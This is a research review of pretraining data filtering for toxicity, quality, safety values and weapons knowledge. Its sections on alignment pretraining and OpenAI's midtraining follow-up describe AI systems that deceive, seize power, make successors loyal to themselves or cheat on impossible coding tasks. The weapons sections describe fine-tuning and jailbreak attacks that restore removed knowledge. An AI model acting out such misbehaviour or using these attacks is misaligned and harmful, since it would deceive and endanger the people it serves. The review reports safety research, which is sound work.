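Longpre and colleagues tested the filters at only one model size, but their work on the age of data shows that a small proxy can miss an effect found in a larger model. A one-year mismatch between the pretraining text and the test lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results by an average of 0.4 points, but lowered a 20-million-parameter model's results by only 0.08 points.

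### Newer toxicity scorers

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) presents HarmFormer, a classifier meant to avoid confusing harmful text with text about harm. It labels each page as toxic, topical or safe for each of five kinds of harm. For example, a page that encourages self-harm is toxic, a page on suicide prevention is topical, and a page on neither is safe. A developer can then remove the toxic pages and keep the topical ones. In the web collections examined, 3.4–10.6% of pages were topical and 2.1–4.1% were toxic.

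HarmFormer has 149 million parameters and was trained on about 250,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, the GPT-4o prompt had an F1 of 0.83 for toxic content, and Perspective had 0.63, mainly because it missed about half of the toxic pages. Many of those pages concerned harms that Perspective was not built to find, such as health misinformation. HarmFormer reached 0.85, but on a test set labelled by the GPT-4o prompt, so this figure measures agreement with GPT-4o. It was best on sexual content (0.91) and worst on hate and violence (0.51). Most of its false positives were pages that report a hateful statement or act without endorsing it, a distinction the three groups are supposed to capture. A filter that uses HarmFormer might therefore remove much reporting on attacks against minorities. The evidence for HarmFormer also covers only label accuracy, whereas Longpre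 and colleagues trained target models on data selected with Perspective.

Coalson and colleagues trained target models to test IF-Guide, their method for using influence scores to find and suppress toxic tokens. They first tried ordinary influence scores on a 160-million-parameter model trained on one billion tokens. Removing the highest-scored 10% of examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

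IF-Guide differs from this in three ways. It subtracts the average gradient for safe continuations from the average for toxic ones, so the effects of common words such as "the" largely cancel. It then scores single tokens and selects about 2% of them, along with their immediate neighbours. Finally, it leaves the selected tokens in the data but reverses their training signal, so the model learns to give them a low probability.

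An ordinary 1-billion-parameter model generated 25 continuations of each prompt, and the most toxic of the 25 scored 0.585 on average, where 1 is the most toxic. Filtering the training text with a toxicity classifier reduced this to 0.375, and IF-Guide reduced it to 0.118. Coalson and colleagues replaced the filtered text with clean text so that the models trained on equal amounts. They also filtered with the same classifier that scored the output, which should favour filtering. When another classifier scored the continuations for subtler toxicity, such as stereotypes, IF-Guide's lead over filtering was smaller (0.245 compared with 0.404).

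IF-Guide also acts on the text more strongly, so this comparison doesn't show that influence scores find toxic text better than a classifier does. A fair test of the scores would penalise the tokens that a toxicity classifier selects. IF-Guide reduced toxicity more than filtering did, but it also lowered accuracy in a test of reading long contexts. Its 1-billion-parameter model completed 46.4% of passages correctly, compared with 49.1% for the filtered model and 50.9% for the ordinary one. Coalson and colleagues attribute such losses partly to their small training set.

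The scores transferred well between models. Coalson and colleagues scored the data with each of four models, from 160 million to about a billion parameters, and trained all four on each set of scores. Using another model's scores instead of its own changed a model's toxicity measure by at most 0.044. The smallest proxy took 7.5 hours to score a billion tokens on one GPU, compared with 145 hours for the largest without any shortcuts. When they fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model using scores from a 1-billion-parameter one, toxicity fell by at least as much as in the smaller models. These tests cover one property and small training sets, but larger scorers gave no consistent advantage, which is encouraging for the use of proxies.

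### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues tested only models that had received no safety training. Most developers now train a model further before release, so a filter should be judged by its effect on the finished model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and found that some toxic pretraining text can help.

They pretrained models with one billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text went from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs for each share. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was prompting, where they instructed the model to be respectful. Another was steering, where they found directions in the model's activations that correspond to toxicity and pushed the activations away from them while the model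 generated text.

Without such treatment, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, up to 20%. After steering, toxicity was lowest in the models trained on 10% 4chan text. The table compares these models with the clean ones. It shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), and loss, which measures errors in predicting ordinary web text. Lower is better for both toxicity and loss.

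| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

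The steering rows make the 4chan models look somewhat better than they should, because the same steering strength damages their general ability more. It is fairer to compare results with a similar loss, such as medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, which both give a loss just under 2.9. At these strengths, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 compared with 13.3).

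Toxic pretraining text also helped with other treatments, though by very different amounts. After supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the ToxiGen score was 37.6 with 10% of 4chan text and 39.3 without. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, it was 27.5 with the 4chan text and 38.9 without. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with automatically generated jailbreaks, which succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one. That difference could easily be chance.

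### Whether a model must represent toxicity to avoid it

Li and colleagues explain these results by how a model stores concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some of them must share directions in its activations. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's. In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and this difference shrank as they added examples of it. If toxicity shares a direction with something harmless, steering away from toxicity will also damage the harmless concept.

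They found some signs of this in the larger models. They trained a probe on each attention head, a component that combines information from different words, to tell toxic from harmless text. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The gain was small, but more heads had very high accuracy, which matters because steering acts on only the 30 best. They also listed the 50 words closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 11 were toxic in the 4chan model, compared with six in the clean one.

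This supports the view that a clear representation of toxicity helps when developers steer a model, but it doesn't show that a model needs one to avoid toxicity. The untreated clean model was less toxic than the untreated 4chan model. The strictest filter that Longpre and colleagues tried halved toxic output, even though the resulting model was the worst at recognising toxicity. If a clear representation were essential, supervised fine-tuning should also have benefited from it more than it did.

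Results from inside the IF-Guide models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Coalson and colleagues took prompts to which an ordinary model responds with a toxic word and measured the probability of that word at each layer. It rose to 0.16 in the ordinary model and 0.13 after DPO, but never exceeded 0.004 in the IF-Guide model. So the IF-Guide model does not make toxic words likely in earlier layers and then suppress them later. It still represents toxicity to some extent, because nearly every prompt produced toxic text when the researchers pushed the model's activations one way along the direction that distinguishes toxic from non-toxic prompts. IF-Guide also trains on toxic tokens, with the signal reversed, so these results are not evidence about models that were never trained on any.

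The 4chan experiment also lacks an important control. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant so that the models wouldn't suffer from having a smaller amount of clean text. The models with more 4chan text therefore had more text in total, ranging from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, and some of the benefit could come from extra informal conversation of any kind. Training another model with the same amount of polite forum text instead of 4chan text would separate this effect from the effect of toxic content.

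Whether a developer should filter out toxic text depends on what happens after pretraining. A model released without further training is less toxic if its data was filtered, while one that will get DPO or steering may do better with some toxic text left in. Developers can also rewrite harmful text, as in *Safety Pretraining*, or label it. Li and colleagues tested a method that marks each pretraining text as toxic or non-toxic and then asks the finished model for non-toxic text. It scored 19.0 on ToxiGen but 30.1 on RTP, hardly better than a model trained on clean data with no treatment. None of this applies to filters for weapons knowledge, which are meant to keep the model from learning the material.

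### How the examples define quality

A quality classifier usually learns to tell a small set of good examples from ordinary web pages, so whoever picks the examples decides what counts as quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI chose Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. For LLaMA, Meta chose pages that Wikipedia cites as references. Neither company asked anyone to rate the quality of individual pages.

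*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) tested GPT-3's quality filter on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter tended to give higher scores to articles from wealthier postal codes, and its scores did not match factual accuracy or literary acclaim. A developer who uses such a filter to remove spam will therefore also remove more text from poorer areas, and the classifier's accuracy on its own test set will not show this.

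These filters nevertheless improve results on benchmarks. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, examines why. An ideal classifier gives a document the score p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) is how common that kind of document is among the good examples and q(x) is how common it is on the web. The ranking therefore depends only on the ratio p(x)/q(x), and a strict filter selects the text least like the ordinary web. Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 20% of the examples and 10% of the web, while exam questions make up 5% of the examples and 0.1% of the web. The ratio is 2 for the articles and 50 for the exam questions, so a strict filter will keep the exam questions and drop the articles, although the articles are four times as common among the examples.

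Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered in this way, using several sets of good examples and several levels of strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. If this happened because the selected text resembled the good examples, the models should also have become better at predicting those examples. For most sets, they improved only up to a point and then got worse as filtering became stricter. With two of the sets, the models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

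To explain this, the researchers divided one set of good examples into ten groups by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scored group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top group was also closest in content to ARC-Easy. So the filter in effect selects among the good examples too, and it happens to favour those that resemble the benchmark. This also explains how training on filtered web text can give better results than training on the good examples themselves, even when there are enough of them.

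The same paper proposes a stricter test of quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on it should do better even at predicting the dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. Mixtures of clean and deliberately corrupted documents passed this test, but text selected by quality classifiers did not. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the classifiers mostly measure style and subject matter. Most of their evidence comes from small models and one benchmark, so the benefit may differ for larger models and broader tests.

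Longpre and colleagues' results fit this account. Their quality classifier gave low scores to biomedical and academic text, yet filtering with it improved answers to questions on those subjects the most, by about 6% at the mildest threshold. It gave high scores to books, but answers to questions about books got worse at every threshold. A developer could not have predicted either effect from the sources' average scores.

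FineWeb-Edu's scorer learned from Llama's ratings of individual pages rather than from a set of good examples, but it still responds to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and about 6% of the pages went from failing to passing the usual threshold of 3. Average scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose even more. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested, so anyone who wants to get text into a training set could improve its chances by changing only the style.

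Part of the problem is the labels. Three human annotators rated each of 100 pages using the same instructions as Llama, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. These were the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz treat the higher scores as errors, but they did not train a model on the rewritten pages. Other developers rewrite poor web pages in the style of Wikipedia because they expect the result to be better training data. If they are right, some of the rewritten pages are better training data, as their higher scores indicate, even though they are no more educational than before.

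## Safety grades and writing about misbehaving AI

Some researchers choose pretraining text to shape a model's values, meaning which requests it will help with and which actions it prefers. One team graded web pages for safety, and another searched for writing about AI systems. In both projects, adding new text improved the models more than removing text did.

### A safety grade for every page

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, graded safe web pages 0 and unsafe ones from 1 to 5. Grade 1 covers mild profanity or a mention of alcohol. Grade 3 covers stereotypes, moderate violence and non-graphic sexual content, and grade 5 covers hate speech, threats and instructions for illegal acts. A page gets the highest grade that applies to any part of it.

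The paper's abstract describes a classifier trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. But the methods section names the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the labeller, and an appendix lists 39,000 training texts, 9,000 of them from toxic collections such as 4chan posts.

Two scorers then graded the pretraining text. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model given the same grading instructions as the labeller. The other was an embedding model with 137 million parameters, fine-tuned on the labels. Each page got the higher of the two grades, because the team wanted to miss as little unsafe text as possible. The table shows how the scorers did on held-out pages that GPT-4o-mini had graded. F1 is an average over the six grades, so it also penalises confusing a 1 with a 2. Llama Guard is a moderation model from Meta.

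| Scorer | Recall, grade 1 and above | Recall, grade 3 and above | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% | 0.35 |
| Embedding model | 77% | 68% | 0.41 |
| Higher of the two grades | 95% | 75% | 0.36 |
| Llama Guard | 10% | 26% | – |
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% | – |

Taking the higher grade raises recall but also marks more safe pages as unsafe, a mistake small language models already tended to make. The team also tried Llama 3.1-8B as a scorer, and it gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, partly for "potential radiation exposure".

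The language model was also larger than the 1.7-billion-parameter target. Reading a page with it takes about 1.4 times as much computation as training the target on that page, so this scorer would save computation only if the target were much larger.

### The filter without the rest of the package

Maini and colleagues trained target models on several versions of the data and gave them all similar instruction and safety training. After that, nearly every model refused harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to undo safety training, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Each row after the second adds something to the row above it:

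| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| All of the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text graded 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten versions of text graded 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| + refusals based on text graded 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, therefore belongs to the whole package. Filtering alone raised the rate by five points.

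For the rewritten text, a language model turned each page into something like a teacher's script or a conversation between parent and child that explains why the subject is sensitive. The refusals are dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The moral education data consists of articles that teach the same lessons.

The tags work differently because they require training on the unsafe text. The team inserted a special marker at 5% of the positions in each unsafe passage, so the model learned to predict the marker near such text. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. The last figure in the table therefore depends partly on a change in how the model generates text. Adding tags only during instruction training left the attack success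 rate at about 30%.

Maini and colleagues think the filtered model did worse because a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. This fits the 4chan experiment, in which some toxic pretraining text made later detoxification easier. The filtered model probably didn't do worse because it was less capable overall, since average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 42.8% without the filter and 42.7% with it. But the paper doesn't report repeated training runs or a model trained with a random share of the text removed, so part of the five-point rise could be chance.

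The experiment also doesn't show whether the filter helped once the other data was in place. Testing that would require a model trained on all of the web text plus the refusals and moral education. The grades were still useful, because they determined which pages to rewrite, turn into refusals or tag. Mistakes matter less when a score is used this way. If a harmless page gets a 2, the model still learns from a rewritten version of it, whereas a filter would remove the page.

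In a follow-up by much of the same team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then added the rewritten text and refusals. Before any further training, and with ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest. This is weak evidence against filtering itself, because the model trained only on safe text also never saw a refusal during pretraining.

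The follow-up complicates the explanation that models need to recognise unsafe text. A probe separated safe from unsafe text best in models that had received the additions from the start. Those models were the safest when the search procedure used the tags, but not under ordinary generation. As with the 4chan models, a clear internal distinction helped when the researchers used it to steer the output.

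### Finding and replacing writing about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower kind of text, writing about AI. Much of this writing, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive people or seize power. A model might learn from it how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way when its prompt identifies it as an AI. The paper calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

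Tice and colleagues found the text with a keyword list and no proxy model. Any one of about 220 terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "RLHF", was enough to flag a page. The list also flagged any page that contained both a term for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". They designed it to catch all 230 hand-labelled examples of writing about hostile AI and similar beings while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. They accepted many false alarms and consider the list unsuitable for production use. One flagged podcast transcript is mostly an advertisement for a networking course, followed by a remark about war with an equally intelligent species.

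The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues replaced those pages with repeats of other pages, so the amount of text stayed the same. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. The unfiltered comparison model started from one that O'Brien and colleagues had already trained.

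Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text with about 1% synthetic documents added. Language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, lectures and film plots, and in each one an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI behaves well in the documents given to one model and badly in those given to the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook. The table shows the share of misaligned choices when the prompt tells the model that it is an AI, where guessing would give 50%.

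| Change to the text | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| AI text removed, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 11% | 9% |

On the matched questions, adding good examples cut misaligned choices by 36 points, compared with 14 for removing text about AI. Once the good examples were in the data, also removing the AI text made little difference, especially after post-training.

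However, the comparison favours the added documents because they targeted the test, with about 2,800 documents showing good behaviour for each matched question. The held-out questions are a fairer test, but they have the same format as the matched ones, and the same model wrote both sets. When Tice and colleagues added stories with kind and reliable AI characters, the models improved far less. The stories may have been too unlike the questions, or too much of their text may have been plot and scenery.

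The evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm is also limited. The unfiltered model scored 45%, close to chance, so it had no strong preference for either action. The filter also removed neutral and technical writing, so the 14-point gain can't be attributed to the negative text alone. Each row of the table comes from a single training run because a run cost about $35,000.

### How much survives later training

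The last two columns of the table show the same models after post-training on about two million conversations and then on preference pairs, including some safety examples. The good examples still had a large effect, which persisted through another 730 million tokens of fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions. But no version of the pretraining data protected the models against emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

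*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that later training influences a model's alignment far more than pretraining text does. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. The table counts against a strong version of this view, since identical post-training left the models 29 points apart on the matched questions. But Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds.

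OpenAI filled that gap with the same synthetic documents and a model about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes the experiment. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. It then used reinforcement learning to train all three in reasoning, without any safety training.

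On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the same order as in the original experiment, with smaller differences. This order did not hold in more realistic tests. On most chat tests, models trained on either set of documents performed similarly, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests of agents, such as whether a model cheats on impossible coding tasks, the three averages did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning changed the results more than the documents had.

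OpenAI's result is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how an AI agent will act. But it covers only about 340 million tokens of one kind of document, so other documents or an earlier start might work better.

### Topic, attitude and effect

A score meant to capture values can measure a text's topic, its attitude to that topic or its effect on a model. Tice and colleagues' keyword list mostly measures topic. Many of their good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the list would probably have flagged most of them. Filtering the finished mixture with this list would have removed the most useful documents in the experiment.

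Maini and colleagues' grades combine topic and attitude. A page can get a 2 for briefly mentioning religion or a controversial subject, and a 5 for calling for violence. Unlike HarmFormer's labels, the grades don't separate harmful text from text about harm, so a history of lynching might get the same 3 as an insult aimed at a social group.

A scorer that judged a document's attitude perfectly could still mispredict how that document affects a model. On one of OpenAI's chat tests of concern for human well-being, models trained on the documents about misbehaving AI behaved better than models trained on those about well-behaved AI. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. Harmless-looking text can also have a bad effect. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) examines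 records of AI agents at work, generated by a model that was instructed to include harmful actions. Fine-tuning on these records caused misalignment even after the harmful actions were removed. The paper does not establish whether the cause is the wording of the records or the order of the agents' steps.

The effect also depends on the rest of the training. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model that saw no bad examples chose the misaligned action 41% of the time after post-training. The rate was 27% for the model that saw them throughout pretraining and 47% for the model that saw them only in midtraining, the last 9% of the text. The model with the 27% rate saw about ten times as many of these documents as the midtraining model, so timing may not be the only cause. But a single fixed score for each document could not have predicted both results, because the same kind of text was followed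 by less misalignment in one model and more in the other.

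## Screening weapons knowledge out of pretraining data

A model trained on tagged unsafe text, as in *Safety Pretraining*, still learns any weapons knowledge the text contains, and Chen and colleagues warn that a jailbreak might bring it out. Methods for removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, often leave it recoverable or damage the model's other abilities. Some developers have therefore tried to keep such text out of pretraining.

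### Anthropic's comparison of scoring methods

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They ran a fine-tuned classifier on the whole corpus that was much smaller than even Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They compared it with fastText, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with a written definition of harm, and a string match that measured how densely a document mentioned dangerous substances and similar names.

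A less direct method, called holdout loss, compares an ordinary language model with a "canary" model that has been fine-tuned on harmful documents or given them in its prompt. A document's score is in effect the ordinary model's average error in predicting its tokens minus the canary's. A high score means that the canary predicts the document much better, so the document probably resembles the harmful ones. This method also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it would have been too expensive for a whole corpus.

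To test the classifiers, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU as the harmless documents. For the harmful ones, they used a version of Sonnet trained to help with any request, which answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. Sonnet with the written definition had the highest F1, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier came second, at 0.94.

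One model wrote every document in this test as an answer to an exam-style question, so the test included none of the forum posts, patents and badly scanned papers found in a web corpus. The test may also have favoured the prompted classifier, because the same model wrote and judged the documents.

Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both datasets had the same number of examples, which makes the unfiltered model much like a random control of equal size. They measured harmful knowledge with WMDP and checked for side effects most closely on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, because an overly strict filter did most of its damage there.

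The researchers tested three filters: the small classifier alone, the small classifier plus the string match, and the small classifier followed by prompted Sonnet. Adding the string match brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that contained the listed names. Although prompted Sonnet had the highest label accuracy of the classifiers, adding it removed the benefit of filtering, and harmful knowledge rose slightly.

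### Why the second classifier removed the benefit

The researchers suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, so F1 on the synthetic test was a poor guide to accuracy on the corpus. They add that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn the distinction from examples. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either.

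The best way to test the researchers' explanation would be to examine the documents on which the two classifiers disagreed. Sonnet was too expensive to run on everything, so it presumably classified only the documents that the small classifier had flagged, and the two could disagree only when Sonnet cleared one. Experts could label a random sample of the real documents that Sonnet cleared, without seeing any scores. If many were harmful, Sonnet must have made mistakes on real text that it rarely made on synthetic text, and the researchers' explanation would hold.

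If most of them turned out to be harmless, Sonnet would have been right about the labels and the filter would still have failed. This could easily happen, because WMDP's questions cover harmless facts that are close to dangerous ones, rather than the dangerous knowledge itself. A model could learn many of the answers from an ordinary review article on virology, which a careful reader applying a definition of harm would judge harmless. A cruder classifier that confused virology with weapons research would remove the article and lower the model's WMDP score.

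A developer could test this possibility by removing only the documents that the small classifier flagged and Sonnet cleared, training a model on the remaining data, and checking whether its WMDP score fell. If it did, models were learning answers from those documents even though Sonnet had cleared them. The developer would then have to decide whether the aim was to remove harmful documents or to lower the benchmark score.

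Chance may also have played some part, since the gap between F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.94 is small, and so was the rise in harmful knowledge. Label accuracy can still matter. In Rathi and Radford's experiments on medical text, more accurate classifiers made stronger filters. But Anthropic could not have chosen the better filter from the F1 scores, and only identified it by pretraining models on the filtered data.

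### The 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues chose the small classifier alone and report that it reduced harmful knowledge by 33%. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. The filter therefore cut the model's margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, a 33% reduction.

Both models scored close to chance, so the proportional reduction is imprecise. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, the unfiltered model knew 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one 7.7%. The researchers give each accuracy as ±0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the filter might have removed between about 22% and 44% of the score above chance. They also chose the threshold from several after seeing the trade-offs, which tends to make the result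 look a little better than it is.

At the same threshold, filtering did not significantly reduce performance in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, or the prediction of prose and code. The mathematics results were noisy, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others.

The experiment is weak evidence about stronger models because Anthropic used a model of "medium" size that knew little about the subject to begin with. A frontier model would have far more knowledge to lose. The researchers also left open how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model on harmful text.

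### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this kind of screening. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Developers can't recall such a model, and others can usually undo its safety training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The team reasoned that weapons knowledge would be much harder to restore if the model had never learned it.

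The work covered only biology. Llama 3.3 70B extracted key terms for the blocklist from 24,453 papers in a collection released with WMDP. A ModernBERT classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then checked the flagged documents. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and more specialised text. The filtered models repeated some text so that all of them trained on the same number of tokens. The two filters differed only in the second stage:

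| Model | Documents removed from web text | Documents removed in midtraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Weak filter | 8.42%, by blocklist | 4.96%, by blocklist and classifier |
| Strong filter | 8.42%, by blocklist | 9.36%, by blocklist |

The classifier therefore played only a small part in these models. It did not screen the first 500 billion tokens, which make up 91% of the training data. In midtraining, it cleared nearly half of the documents that the blocklist had flagged. The team replaced the removed documents with others that had been flagged and then cleared, to keep the amount of science in the data similar.

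A word list with low precision thus did most of the filtering, and the great majority of the web documents it removed must have been harmless. The team accepted this because they would rather remove too much than miss something.

### Measuring what the models did not know

WMDP's biology questions partly test exam technique. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, close to the 50% they set as the target for their unfiltered model. They therefore made two stricter versions. The first dropped the questions that three other language models could all guess from the answer options alone, which left 868. The second, which they call the cloze version, had 1,076 questions and never showed the model the options together. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, corrected for length, and counted the most probable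 answer as its choice.

The same weakness affects Anthropic's figure. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance. If some of those points came from cues such as answer length, which a filter would not remove, the filter removed more than a third of the real knowledge. But if the text it removed had also helped the model use such cues, part of the drop in score was not a loss of knowledge.

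The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on a chosen subject. Lower scores are better for a safeguard, so circuit breaking worked better on this version. Neither method had more than a minor effect on tests of general abilities, including reading comprehension, common sense and the parts of MMLU outside biology.

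### Resistance to further fine-tuning

The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning each model on the papers that had supplied the blocklist, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as the models with only post-training safeguards. Even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that filtering had prevented the models from learning the material, whereas circuit breaking had mostly made it harder to access.

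The attack still took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and its 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the text the model was trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. They expect finding good data to be the attacker's main difficulty, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce and cover only a fairly harmless substitute for the real material. It is unknown how much data an attacker would need to teach the model truly dangerous knowledge.

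Filtering gave no protection when someone supplied the missing information. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy to answer with the abstract and hard for a non-expert without it. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one, because they could still understand facts they hadn't learned in training. Models with circuit breaking resisted this test, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave it both kinds of protection. No combination of defenses held up when fine-tuning was combined with a prompt that contained the abstract.

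This matters most for agents that can search the web, though a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model. The ability could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, which could train a model without weapons knowledge and give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database that supplies it.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with glaring ones, and added the results to the midtraining data. This worked no better than filtering alone. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores on the biology questions, even though false statements can't teach true answers. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models exploit cues in the questions.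 A classifier could therefore correctly label these documents as free of dangerous facts and still mispredict their effect on the benchmark.

### Knowledge and behaviour

These results seem to conflict with the 4chan experiment and *Safety Pretraining*, where models that had trained on some unsafe text were sometimes easier to make safe. O'Brien and colleagues retested models from *Safety Pretraining* with their own stronger attacks. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts with a series of examples could still get harmful answers from them.

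The team's explanation is that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. A specific laboratory finding may appear in only a handful of documents, and a model trained without them can't infer it from the rest of its data. Abuse requires no such precise information. Even without toxic forums, the training data still contains the words and descriptions of quarrels, and the model can learn the tone from a few examples. For the same reason, a model may benefit from training on enough bad behaviour to recognise it.

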